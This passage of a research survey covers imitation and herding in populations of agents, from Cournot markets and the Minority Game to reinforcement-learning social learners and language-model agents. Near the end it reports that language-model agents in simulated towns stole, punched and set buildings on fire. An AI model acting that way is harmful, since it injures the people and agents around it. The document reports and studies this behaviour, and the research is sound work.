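*From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for populations made up only of imitators. The extension was not obvious, since imitators are less likely to settle than best-responders. In both cases, appreciable swings occur in small populations, so the result offers little reassurance about a group of five or 50.

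### Rare mistakes

Agents that follow fixed rules stay in an equilibrium once they reach it, but real agents make mistakes. If a game has several equilibria, rare mistakes can determine which one lasts.

Suppose ten best-responders play a coordination game in which A is the better choice if at least four of them chose it in the last round. Each agent revises its choice every round and takes the wrong action 1% of the time. If they all start on B, they need at least four simultaneous mistakes to move to A, which happens about once in 500,000 rounds. Moving back takes at least seven, which happens about once in 860 billion rounds. In the long run, the group therefore spends almost all its time on A.

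Sobel describes several objections to using this method to predict behaviour. The prediction depends on mistakes being equally likely in every state. It can also take an extremely long time to come true, a point on which Sobel cites the economist Glenn Ellison. In the example, a group that starts on B would probably still be on B after 100,000 rounds.

The wait is much shorter if a single mistake can move the group, as it can in some markets where imitators compete with best-responders.

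### Imitators can out-earn optimisers

In *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, Schipper (2005) set out to prove Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that competition favours firms that maximise profit, because they drive out those that do not, but found the opposite.

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much of the same product to make, and their total output determines the price. In Schipper's model, all firms have the same costs. Imitators see every firm's output and profit from the last period and copy the output of the most profitable firm. Optimisers, the best-responders, choose the most profitable output given what the others made last period. In each period, every firm has some chance to revise its output. Firms occasionally make a mistake and pick an output at random.

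Suppose one imitator and one optimiser each earn 12 minus their combined output on every unit they produce. The optimiser does best by producing half the difference between 12 and the imitator's output.

| Imitator's output | Optimiser's output | Profit per unit | Imitator's profit | Optimiser's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

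Without mistakes, the market can stay in any of these states, because the optimiser is already making its best reply and the imitator sees no firm earning more than it does. Only the state in the first row is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm could earn more by changing its own output.

The imitator gains because it does not cut its output when its profit falls. Suppose the firms are in the Nash equilibrium and the imitator makes 6 units by mistake. Its profit falls from 16 to 12, but the optimiser's falls to 8, so the imitator sees itself as the more successful firm and keeps making 6. The optimiser then cuts its output to 3, and the imitator's profit rises to 18.

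A mistake in the other direction does not last. If the imitator makes only 2 units, the optimiser expands to 5 and earns 25, while the imitator earns 10. The imitator then copies this output of 5. The optimiser's best reply is now 3.5, so the imitator earns 17.5 and the optimiser earns 12.25.

One mistake can also take the market back to the Nash equilibrium, so imitators and optimisers sometimes earn the same. But Schipper proved that when mistakes are very rare, imitators earn strictly more than optimisers in the long run. This holds for any number of firms and does not depend on optimisers paying for better information. It also seems to hold for more sophisticated optimisers.

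Whether the other agent gives way to an imitator depends on the kind of game. Schipper cites work by Kaarbøe and Tieman on games in which each agent wants to do more when the others do more. In these games, imitators and best-responders can settle only in a Nash equilibrium, so the imitator cannot rely on the best-responder to give way.

Schipper suggests that imitators would drive optimisers out of the market, but the model keeps the number of each type fixed. An optimiser that earns less than an imitator also would not necessarily gain by becoming one. If the optimiser in the example became an imitator, any firm that raised its output slightly above 4 by mistake would earn more than the other, which would then copy it. Further mistakes would tend to push output up until both firms made 6 units and earned nothing. An optimiser facing an imitator that makes 6 units earns 9, which is half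 its rival's profit but more than it would earn if both firms were imitators making 6 units.

Selection based on relative profit would therefore favour imitators, but a firm that cared only about its own long-run profit might prefer to remain an optimiser. More imitation would raise output and lower prices, which would benefit customers.

People may stop imitating when it lowers their profits. In an experiment, Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that participants were drawn to imitation at first but later learned to avoid it and cooperate. An imitator in Schipper's model cannot learn this, because it compares its profit only with other firms' profits in the last period, not with its own earlier profits.

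## When the less crowded choice wins: the Minority Game

The fishing crews revised their choices one at a time, and the proofs that such groups settle depend on this. Drivers choosing between two roads often decide at the same moment, so each has to guess what the others will do.

### The bar problem

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) gives the standard example of this problem, based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursdays. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, and people know only how many came in past weeks.

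Any forecast that everybody shares defeats itself. If they all expect 30 people, all 100 go, and if they all expect 80, nobody does.

Arthur simulated people with different forecasts. He wrote several dozen forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each agent a random handful. Every week, each agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. If too many agents used rules that predicted a crowd, the bar was quiet, so those rules were wrong and agents became less likely to use them. Attendance would not have averaged 60 if every rule had always predicted fewer than 60, because all 100 agents would then have gone every week.

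### The Minority Game and its volatility

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) turned the bar problem into the Minority Game. An odd number of players choose side A or B at the same time, and those on the less crowded side win. Players know only which side won in each of the last M rounds.

A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history. With M = 3 there are eight histories, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. Each player receives a few tables at random, keeps track of how well each would have done, and uses the best one so far.

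Each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, and the sum is the net vote. Volatility measures the swings in this game as the variance of the net vote from round to round. If each winner gains a point and each loser loses one, the group's total loss equals the size of the net vote. A group of 101 players loses one point when it splits 51 to 50, but 39 points when it splits 70 to 31.

The usual benchmark is a group whose members vote by tossing fair coins. Each vote then has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent votes add, so a group of 101 players has a volatility of 101. The net vote is typically around 10 in either direction.

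Suppose that ten of the players act as one block, as if they shared a coin. The block contributes either +10 or −10, which has a variance of 100. The other 91 players contribute a variance of 91, so the volatility is 191, nearly double what it would be if all 101 players chose independently. If all 101 acted as one block, the volatility would be 10,201.

The same calculation works if players only tend to act alike. If N players each choose both sides equally often, and the average correlation between two players' votes is ρ, then:

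volatility / N = 1 + (N − 1)ρ

In the example, only 45 of the 5,050 pairs of players are in the block, so ρ is 0.009. Larger groups are even more sensitive. With 1,001 players, an average correlation of 0.001 doubles the volatility.

Blocks can also cancel each other out. If ten players follow the same coin toss and another ten always do the opposite, those 20 add nothing to the volatility, which falls to 81, lower than if everyone tossed their own coin. *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game* explains the game's volatility in terms of such opposing groups.

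In another test, Challet and Zhang occasionally replaced the worst player with a copy of the best, including its tables. The swings shrank over time if each copy could receive one new table. When the copies were exact, the population eventually consisted of copies of one player, and the swings became enormous.

### Why a little copying can help

Blocks raise volatility, but the physicist František Slanina found in *Harms and benefits from social imitation* (2001) that whether copying does harm depends on how much of it there is.

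Slanina placed 1,001 players in a line. A fraction p of them were potential imitators, who copied their left-hand neighbour's choice whenever that neighbour had accumulated more wealth, and paid the neighbour a small share of their gains. The other players, and potential imitators with poorer neighbours, used their own tables. This payoff-based copying can form chains, because the neighbour may also be copying someone.

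The players remembered the last five, six or seven rounds. In each case, volatility was lowest at an intermediate value of p, and that value was lower when memory was longer. With a memory of seven rounds, volatility was well above its level without copying if every player was a potential imitator.

A little copying helped because the players were already moving in blocks. When memories are short, few tables are substantially different, so many players use similar ones. An imitator stops following its own table and may therefore leave a large block for a smaller one.

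Suppose 30 of the 101 players use the same table and the other 71 choose independently. The volatility is 30² + 71 = 971. The table shows what happens if some of the 30 start copying.

| Who copies | Volatility |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 971 |
| 15 of the block, each copying a different independent player | 15² + 15 × 2² + 56 = 341 |
| 15 of the block, all copying the same independent player | 15² + 16² + 70 = 551 |
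| Everyone copies one player | 101² = 10,201 |

If all 101 players had been independent to begin with, the same 15 imitators would have raised the volatility from 101 to 131.

Anghel, Toroczkai and colleagues give this explanation for a similar result in *Competition in Social Networks*. In their simulations, 101 players saw their contacts' predictions through a random network, and each followed the contact with the best record, unless its own was better. When players remembered two rounds and had roughly 10 to 20 contacts each, the group could do better than one that tossed coins. In one of the best runs, the number of players on a given side typically varied by about one, compared with five for coin tosses. With many more contacts, the most successful players attracted large followings, which formed new blocks. When players remembered eight rounds, their tables were already varied, and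 copying in highly connected networks made the group do worse.

The benefits in Slanina's model were uneven. If potential imitators could never change type, groups of poor players stayed poor. Letting players switch types narrowed the gap between rich and poor, but average wealth then grew more slowly.

### Mixing stronger and weaker language models

Agents can also form a block without copying. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), agents built on a stronger language model played the Minority Game with agents built on a weaker one. Each agent saw which side had won in recent rounds and its own choices and score, but not what any other agent chose, so none of them were imitators.

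Chong and colleagues first worked out when a stronger model should have an advantage. Suppose that, after a given history, the weaker agents lean toward one side. Each chooses that side with probability ½ + e, so on average it contributes 2e votes to it. Each stronger agent detects the lean and chooses the opposite side with probability q, which contributes 2q − 1 votes against it on average. If a share f of the agents are stronger, the expected net vote per agent for the side that the weaker agents favour is:

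D(f) = 2e(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

While D is positive, the side that the weaker agents favour is the crowded one, so most of the stronger agents win. Setting D to zero gives the threshold share:

f* = 2e/(2e + 2q − 1)

With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. The table shows the expected votes in a group of about 1,000 agents.

| Share of stronger agents | Net votes of the weaker agents for their favoured side | Net votes of the stronger agents against it | Who tends to win |
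|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 60 | Stronger agents |
| 25% | 150 | 150 | Neither |
| 50% | 100 | 300 | Weaker agents |

A more reliable model lowers the threshold at which the stronger agents lose their advantage, because each of them adds more to the crowd on its own side. If q were 1, the threshold would be a share of about 17%.

### Herding or sharing

What happens above the threshold depends on whether the stronger agents allow for one another. Chong and colleagues compare two extremes.

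In the herding case, the stronger agents all keep following the same rule. Below the threshold, each stronger agent earns an average of 0.6 points a round and each weaker agent loses 0.2, a difference of 0.8. Above the threshold, each stronger agent loses 0.6 and each weaker agent earns 0.2, and in a large group this reversal is abrupt.

In the sharing case, the stronger agents divide between the two sides so that as many of them as possible win. If they make up half of a group of 1,000, about 300 of them can join the 200 weaker agents on the less crowded side, and the other 200 must lose. The stronger agents then earn 0.2 points on average and the weaker ones still lose 0.2, an advantage of 0.4. In general, the advantage above the threshold is 2e/f, which shrinks as the share f grows but never becomes negative. It does not depend on q, so a more capable model would not increase it.

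Sharing is stable once the agents reach it, because if one more agent joined the winning side, that side would lose. But identical agents that choose simultaneously have no obvious way to decide which of them should lose, so they would have to take turns or choose at random.

### The pilot with 11 agents

Chong and colleagues tested these predictions with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Each game had 11 agents and lasted 100 rounds, but only the last 50 counted. The agents saw the last three winning sides. The table gives the stronger agents' advantage in points per round, and the predictions are for groups of 11.

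| Stronger agents | Measured advantage | Prediction if they herd | Prediction if they share | Volatility per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | 1.60 |

The results are much closer to herding than to sharing. Two stronger agents' choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while the weaker agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. When all 11 agents used the stronger model, each lost 0.40 points a round and volatility per agent reached 2.59. Eleven agents tossing coins would have lost about 0.25 points each per round, and agents in a group using only the weaker model lost 0.26 each.

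The evidence for the threshold is weaker. Chong and colleagues estimated e at 0.039 and q at 0.737 from the agents' behaviour, which gives a predicted threshold of 0.14. They measured 0.13, but the prediction's 95% range is 0.07 to 0.25. Each row of the table covers only two or three games. The advantage of a single stronger agent has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be due to chance. Even that agent lost points on average.

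The loss with six stronger agents also doesn't show that they understood the crowd. Six of 11 agents are a majority, so they lose whenever they all make the same choice, whatever their reason. The stronger agents chose against the weaker agents' lean 54% of the time, between the 50% expected if they ignored it and the 60% that the herding model predicts. The evidence that they acted alike is much stronger than the evidence that they had found a pattern worth acting on.

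### Acting alike without copying

In the formula, volatility depends on the correlation between agents' choices, whatever causes it. Agents that reason alike from the same history therefore produce the same swings as agents that copy one another, if their choices are equally correlated. Preventing agents from seeing one another's choices would not stop the swings caused by similar reasoning.

Other experiments find that copies of a language model struggle to behave differently. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked pairs of subjects open-ended questions, such as naming a city. Even when rewarded for giving different answers, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time on average across 16 models, compared with 4% for pairs of people. Telling a model that it faced a copy of itself made little difference. Sinishaw, Zhu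 and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found that knowing this helped when two agents needed to match but gave them no way to choose different roles.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a small version of the El Farol problem with three or four language-model agents. The bar was too full in 54% of rounds with smaller models and 73% with larger ones. If the agents had chosen at random with the right probability, it would have been too full in only about 26% or 31% of rounds, depending on the set-up. However, that benchmark minimises crowding rather than maximising each agent's payoff. With three agents and room for one, agents that randomise in their own interest would each go half the time, and the bar would be too full in half of all rounds. The smaller models' result is therefore not clear evidence of herding. The larger models' result is more suggestive,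 but other features of the set-up also varied with model size.

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small Qwen model played an El Farol game. The group tended to do worse when agents could see more of one another's past choices. The agents tended to do the opposite of what they saw. If many agents see the same crowd and avoid it at the same time, they form a new crowd on the other side.

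### Why private randomness failed in the pilot

Identical agents can break up a block by making some of their choices at random. If each stronger agent tosses a coin for a fraction r of its choices, its average vote against the weaker agents' favoured side falls from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1). To keep its advantage above the original threshold, r has to be greater than:

r* = 1 − 2e(1 − f)/[(2q − 1)f]

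With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, this is 22% of choices when 30% of the agents are stronger, 67% when half are, and 92% when 80% are. The right amount of randomness therefore depends on how many other agents use the same model, which an agent may not know. A fixed rate of randomness moves the threshold without removing it. If the stronger agents tossed a coin for half their choices, the threshold would rise from 25% to 40%, but their advantage below the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

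Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number between 0 and 1 every round, which it could use in any way. With six stronger agents, the correlation between their choices fell from 0.25 to 0.09 and volatility per agent fell from 1.60 to 1.06, but they still did worse than the weaker agents by 0.24 points. With two or three stronger agents, their advantage stayed close to zero, and a single stronger agent lost the small advantage it had seemed to have.

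One likely reason is that the agents made little use of the number. The simplest rule is to choose A if the number is below one half. The stronger agents' choices matched this rule 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, which suggests that they followed it for about a sixth of their choices. By the formula above, with the pilot's estimates of e and q, they needed to randomise about 26% of their choices in groups with two stronger agents, 56% with three and 86% with six. The formula assumes a large group, but the agents fell well short of these figures. The check could also have missed agents that used the number in some other way.

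The test was harder to interpret because the weaker agents also received random numbers. When they played only among themselves, their losses fell from 0.26 to 0.21 points a round with the random numbers, so the stronger agents faced better opponents. Also, only one game had six stronger agents and random numbers.

Other remedies change the agents' options or the make-up of the group. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, models gave different answers more often if they first listed many valid answers and then picked one at random. Pairing different models or making their outputs more random also helped, but either change made it harder for the models to agree when agreement was rewarded.

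Another method is to fix some agents' choices in advance. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling herding in minority game systems*, simulated agents that guessed the less crowded side from their neighbours' last choices. In one set of simulations, the group did best when about 40% of the agents had fixed choices. Fixing more agents' choices reduces the swings, but if most of the fixed agents are on one side, that side stays crowded permanently.

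### When there is a right answer

Agreement only hurts in the Minority Game, because neither side is better in itself, but it can help in a market whose price should match an asset's true value. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, varying the share of language-model traders from zero to 100%. The rest were noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90.

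When the traders had accurate information about this value, the price followed it more closely as the share of language-model traders rose. This was true of all three models tested. The models acted alike, but in a way that corrected the price.

The result reversed when every trader also read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The average pricing error then grew with the share of language-model traders, reaching five to seven times the error in a market of noise traders. The comments also told the traders to act on the lower estimate, so the experiment measures how readily they follow bad advice as well as how similarly they reason.

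Adding more traders does not remove a shared error. If each trader's error has variance s² and the average correlation between two traders' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is:

(1 − ρ)s²/N + ρs²

Only the first term disappears as N grows. In a separate test with seven models, Ross and colleagues estimated that averaging any number of models could remove only about half the variance of a single model's errors.

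More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Using several providers may therefore help less than expected. The evidence for this trend is weaker than the significance tests suggest, because they treat the 21 pairs of models as independent although each model appears in six pairs.

Reading the same documents can also make agents act alike. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* (Song, 2026), trading agents that could not communicate looked up documents before each decision. As the share of documents they had in common rose from 0% to 100%, the average correlation between their actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41, but their profits did not consistently improve. In a Minority Game with 101 players, those correlations would make volatility about 5 and 42 times as high, respectively, as if the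 players chose by coin toss.

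## Reinforcement learners that learn when to copy

In most of the models so far, a designer decides in advance how each imitator copies. Reinforcement learning lets an agent develop its own rule. The agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

An agent trained this way could discover that copying helps, but it can also train alongside an expert the whole time and learn nothing from it.

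### Why a nearby expert may not help

Suppose that a novice has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and that it earns a reward only at the goal. An expert does all this in plain view. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to show what goes wrong. Many algorithms adjust the novice's settings θ in this direction:

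Σ_t ∇_θ ln π_θ(a_t | s_t) × R_t

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the novice takes action a_t when it observes s_t, and R_t is the total reward it collects afterward. If the novice never reaches the goal, every R_t is zero, so the sum is zero and the novice learns nothing from the episode, whatever the expert did in front of it.

### The Goal Cycle experiments

Ndousse and colleagues built a grid world called Goal Cycle, with three goal tiles that look identical. An agent earns 1 point for the first goal it reaches and for each later goal it visits in the correct order, and loses 1.5 points for visiting a goal out of order. The tiles are in new places in every episode, so an agent can find the order only by testing it or by watching another agent.

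After the first goal, a random guess is right half the time and loses 0.25 points on average. Guessing is worthwhile only if the agent has learned to use the information it gains from the guess. An agent that has not learned this does better by stopping after one goal.

Each novice usually trained alongside two experts. It could see them only when they were in its field of view, and it had no direct access to their observations or actions. But agents turned from red to blue as they collected rewards and back to red after a penalty, so a novice could see which agents were doing well.

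The novices also had a second training task, which was to predict their own next observation. If ŝ_(t+1) is the prediction and s_(t+1) is what the novice then sees, training reduces the average error:

(1/T) Σ_t |s_(t+1) − ŝ_(t+1)|

When an expert in view walks to a goal, the novice's prediction will be wrong unless it has learned how experts move. This error changes the novice's neural network even in episodes without reward. The same network chooses the novice's actions, so what it learns about experts can help it earn points. The prediction task doesn't reward copying, and a novice that loses points by following another agent can learn to stop.

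Agents that trained alone all stopped after the first goal, even with the prediction task. So did novices that trained with experts but without an added task. When novices trained with experts and had the prediction task, most runs produced novices that outscored the experts, although some runs failed completely.

The novices outscored the experts by free-riding. They waited while an expert tested the goals and incurred the penalties for mistakes, then followed it once it had found the order. When Ndousse and colleagues removed these penalties, agents no longer learned to rely on experts.

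### New environments and missing experts

Ndousse and colleagues then moved the trained agents, without further training, to a version with four goals and to two larger worlds with walls. Each new world had its own experts. The social learners, novices that had learned to use experts, did better than both agents trained alone and agents trained by imitation learning, which reproduces recorded expert behaviour. The recordings came from the three-goal world, so the imitation-trained agents repeated habits that no longer worked, while the social learners could follow the new experts.

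This skill made the novices dependent on experts. In one closely tracked run, the novice at first did well both with experts and alone. After about 500,000 episodes, it kept improving with experts but got worse alone. It had learned to follow experts when they were present and otherwise to avoid exploring.

Changing the training mixture prevented this. The researchers trained a copy of the novice from the same point, with 75% solo episodes and 25% episodes with experts. It stayed good at using experts, and it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone. It had learned a strategy from the experts that solitary agents never found, and the solo episodes gave it a reason to keep practising that strategy. This comparison follows a single novice, so the best mixture could be quite different for other novices.

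### An expert that leaves partway through

Mixing solo and social episodes teaches an agent to cope with either situation, but not to remember what an expert showed it a few minutes earlier. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents to remember demonstrations by using expert dropout, in which the expert appears and disappears at random within an episode. The agents trained in a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle with obstacles and at least four goals.

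They measured how much an agent gained from the expert with this score:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, leaves halfway, or never appears. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing has a CT of about 0.75, because it scores nothing after the expert leaves. An agent that also remembers the route perfectly has a CT of about 1.

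In a simple world, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. CT later fell toward zero while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed the expert. Agents that trained without an expert never learned to do this. When the training worlds kept getting harder, the agents continued to rely on demonstrations.

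Dropout greatly improved recall. In one test, the expert left after 900 steps. Agents trained with dropout kept scoring well for several more periods of 900 steps, while agents whose expert had always been present during training stopped scoring almost immediately.

Each task had two equally good solutions, one in each direction around the goals. In 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown, which is strong evidence that it was copying rather than finding the order itself.

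The agent also copied mistakes. If the expert showed a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the expert had left. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with experts that were almost always right, and suggest training with a mix of good and bad ones. The agent tolerated random errors better than a consistently wrong route. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that the agent could still work out and remember the route when up to 30% of the expert's movement was noise.

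*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) later tested the method of Ndousse and colleagues in a more complex world, with less encouraging results. Novices were placed with experts in a game similar to Minecraft, where agents gather materials and make tools. The method gave a CT of −0.01, with a margin of error of 0.08. However, agents that could not see the expert already achieved 15.4 of the game's 22 goals on average, compared with 15.8 for the expert. Even a novice that matched the expert would have had a CT of only about 0.03, too small for the experiment to detect.

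When Ye and colleagues trained four agents together without experts, the agents benefited from one another's crafting tables. Over 90% of the time an agent used a table, another agent had built it. An agent can use a table without having watched anyone make it, so this benefit does not require copying.

### Deciding whom to trust

An agent that sees only others' actions needs some way to tell an expert from an agent that is confused or wants something else. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, propose a method for repeated choices among several options. Let π(a) be the learner's current estimate of the probability that option a is best, and let q_i(a) be how often agent i has recently chosen it. The method amounts to following the agent with the highest value of:

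Z_i = Σ_a π(a) q_i(a)^(1/c)

The constant c is between 0 and 1. The learner also calculates a score for itself, using π in place of q_i, and relies on its own judgment if that score is the highest. The table shows the scores for ten options with c = ½.

| Agent | Score when the learner knows nothing | Score when the learner is 90% sure that B is best |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.01 | 0.01 |
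| Always chooses the same poor option | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Always chooses B | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The learner itself | 0.01 | 0.73 |

At first, the score is higher for any agent that chooses consistently, even one that is consistently wrong. The learner then discovers from its own results that the option is poor. In the simulations, the learner at first followed an agent that always chose the second-best option, then stopped following it.

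Mirzaei and colleagues also put the learner in groups with three agents that always chose the worst option, two that chose at random and one useful agent. The learner still picked out the useful one. Two older methods, which assume that others' choices are informative on average, did very poorly. With a single perfect agent to watch, one of the older methods usually did better than the learner, because caution about copying has no benefit when the only agent to copy is always right.

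In engineering, the expert that a learner consults is often an existing control program. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) compared methods for using such advice, training each method 50 or 100 times on each task. They degraded the experts by tuning them badly, biasing their actions or adding noise to their observations. No method was best in every setting. When the expert was already about as good as a learner could become, one method did worse than learning without an expert. On some tasks with very good experts, no method that kept consulting the expert surpassed it within a million training steps.

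### Free-riding on others' exploration

The novices in Goal Cycle rely on experts to explore, and theory shows how much an agent can gain this way. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, measured an agent's regret, the total payoff it loses compared with always choosing the best option. The regret of an agent learning alone grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, because the agent can never completely stop testing the alternatives. An agent that watches a competent explorer can keep its regret below a fixed limit forever. With standard learning algorithms, it needs to see only how often the explorer chooses each option, not the results.

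In the opening example, A averaged 6 points a round and B averaged 7. According to a standard long-run formula, an efficient explorer has to try A about 100 more times for every tenfold increase in the number of rounds, and so loses about 100 more points. A free-rider avoids this growing loss, but only while someone else keeps testing.

Jha and colleagues tested whether agents can learn to manage this balance. Groups of ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Before choosing, each agent could look at another's last choice and payoff. A simple algorithm treated the other agents as options too. It learned whether to watch a particular agent or nobody, and added a bonus for sources it had tried less often. Agents using it earned about 26 points more over the 100 rounds than agents using the same kind of algorithm on their own. They still had an advantage when the payoffs changed every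 25 rounds.

Three language models in the same task did not clearly gain from watching one another. When GPT-OSS-20B agents copied an option, it was better than anything they had found themselves in 93% of the cases that could be compared. But groups of these agents tried far fewer options and earned 21% less in total than agents working alone.

Jha and colleagues then blocked copying in 15% of turns and required the agent to try an option it had neither chosen nor seen, if any remained. GPT-OSS groups explored more, but none of the models reliably did better than solo agents under the same rule. The agents also had to judge when a discovery was worth switching to, which forced exploration does not teach.

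Giving agents a stake in others' success does not reliably help. In *PIMAEX* (2025), agents could either consume a resource or explore for ways to increase its yield. Two of the agents that received a share of the rewards others earned for exploring mostly consumed. Ye and colleagues found that agents achieved less when they all received one shared reward, probably because no agent could tell which of its own actions had helped.

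Agents can also free-ride, letting a partner do the work. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that agents trained together often learn this and then perform badly with new partners. Training them to be averse to the risk that a partner behaves differently reduced free-riding, and above a certain level of risk aversion it disappeared. A free-rider loses the most if its partner stops working, so a risk-averse agent has a reason to contribute.

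### What a learned rule adds

Ha and Jeong (2022) directly compared learned and fixed rules in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*. In their simulations, 100 agents searched for the best 15-bit string on a landscape with many peaks. At each of 200 steps, every agent saw the solutions and scores of three others. All the agents used the same strategy, which training gradually improved.

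The agents first searched at random, then copied the majority, and later copied the best solution in view. Finally, they learned to copy the best solution only if it was better than their own, and otherwise to search at random. Their average score over a run was 83.0, compared with 77.5 for the best of 12 fixed rules. That rule also copied better solutions and otherwise searched at random, so the agents had rediscovered its main idea through training and improved on it.

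The agents shared one strategy, so a change that made one of them explore made all of them explore. When agents learn separately, a change in one agent's strategy does not directly change the others'. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026) independently trained 50 agents to find targets they could not see. Each agent could see whether another agent in front of it had recently found a target.

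If a target stayed available to the other agents, what the agents learned depended on how far they could see. Those with short vision found targets at about the same rate as an agent that could see nobody, and searched in much the same way when no other agent was in view. In one set-up, the behaviour changed when their vision reached about six steps. The agents then wandered at random until they saw a successful agent, at which point they headed straight toward it. This helped them find targets faster.

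When a target became temporarily unavailable to everyone after one agent found it, the agents learned to follow only if they could see so far that the target would probably have recovered by the time they arrived. A fixed rule of following successful agents would have sent them to empty targets. The agents learned to account for whether a success could be shared, which the imitators among the fishing crews could not do.

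A learned rule for when to copy can depend on how reliable the other agent is, how good the learner's own solution is, and whether following still offers any benefit. But the rule reflects the conditions of training. For example, Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent kept repeating a wrong route because its training had never required it to disregard an expert.

These studies provide little evidence about groups in which most members copy and a minority explore. In the experiments with experts, a single learner usually watched one to six others. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), each new agent learns beside members of the previous generation that no longer change, so it never copies an agent that is still learning. Ha and Jeong, Jha and colleagues, and Muñoz-Gil and colleagues studied groups in which every agent could both copy and explore.

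None of them varied the share of members able to copy between these extremes. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues suggest a related future experiment in which only some of the agents learn and the rest follow fixed strategies. The share could matter because a group made up entirely of novices like the dependent one in Goal Cycle would probably stop after their first goals, each waiting for another to test the order.

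## Mixed populations of language-model agents over long runs

The novices in Goal Cycle learned to follow experts because training rewarded it. Agents built on language models can influence one another without further training, because each can read what the others write and remember what they do. In the song charts and the Minority Game, agents took part for anywhere from a single visit to 100 rounds. Runs of several days leave time for alliances, feuds and deaths, which makes copying harder to distinguish from other kinds of influence.

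### Fifteen days in Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five separate simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten language-model agents and the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The mixed town had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents.

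The agents could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools. They could talk, publish, vote and give one another credits, and they could also punch, steal and set buildings on fire. Each agent lost energy constantly and died if its energy reached zero. Recharging took credits. To earn them, agents presented their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. A proposal with 70% support could change the rules or remove an agent.

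Before each turn, an agent saw where the other residents were and roughly how many credits each had, along with its own memories, relationships and recent conversations. It could also read public posts. Victims and bystanders knew who had committed a theft. Agents could therefore see much of what others did and some of the results, but they were instructed not to simply follow others. The instructions on violence were less clear, because they described it as criminal but also listed punching as a way to gain influence, which every agent needed.

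An online account from the company behind the platform, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives these totals:

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini only | 10 | 683 |
| Grok only | 0, after about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini only | 0, within seven days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but did not do what they needed to survive.

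These numbers are approximate. In their breakdown by agent, Akkil and colleagues list 237 violations for the mixed world, not 352, and they give both 28 and 56 as the number of fires one agent set. They ran each world several times and found the same general pattern, but they report figures from only one run of each.

### Whether the agents absorbed one another's norms

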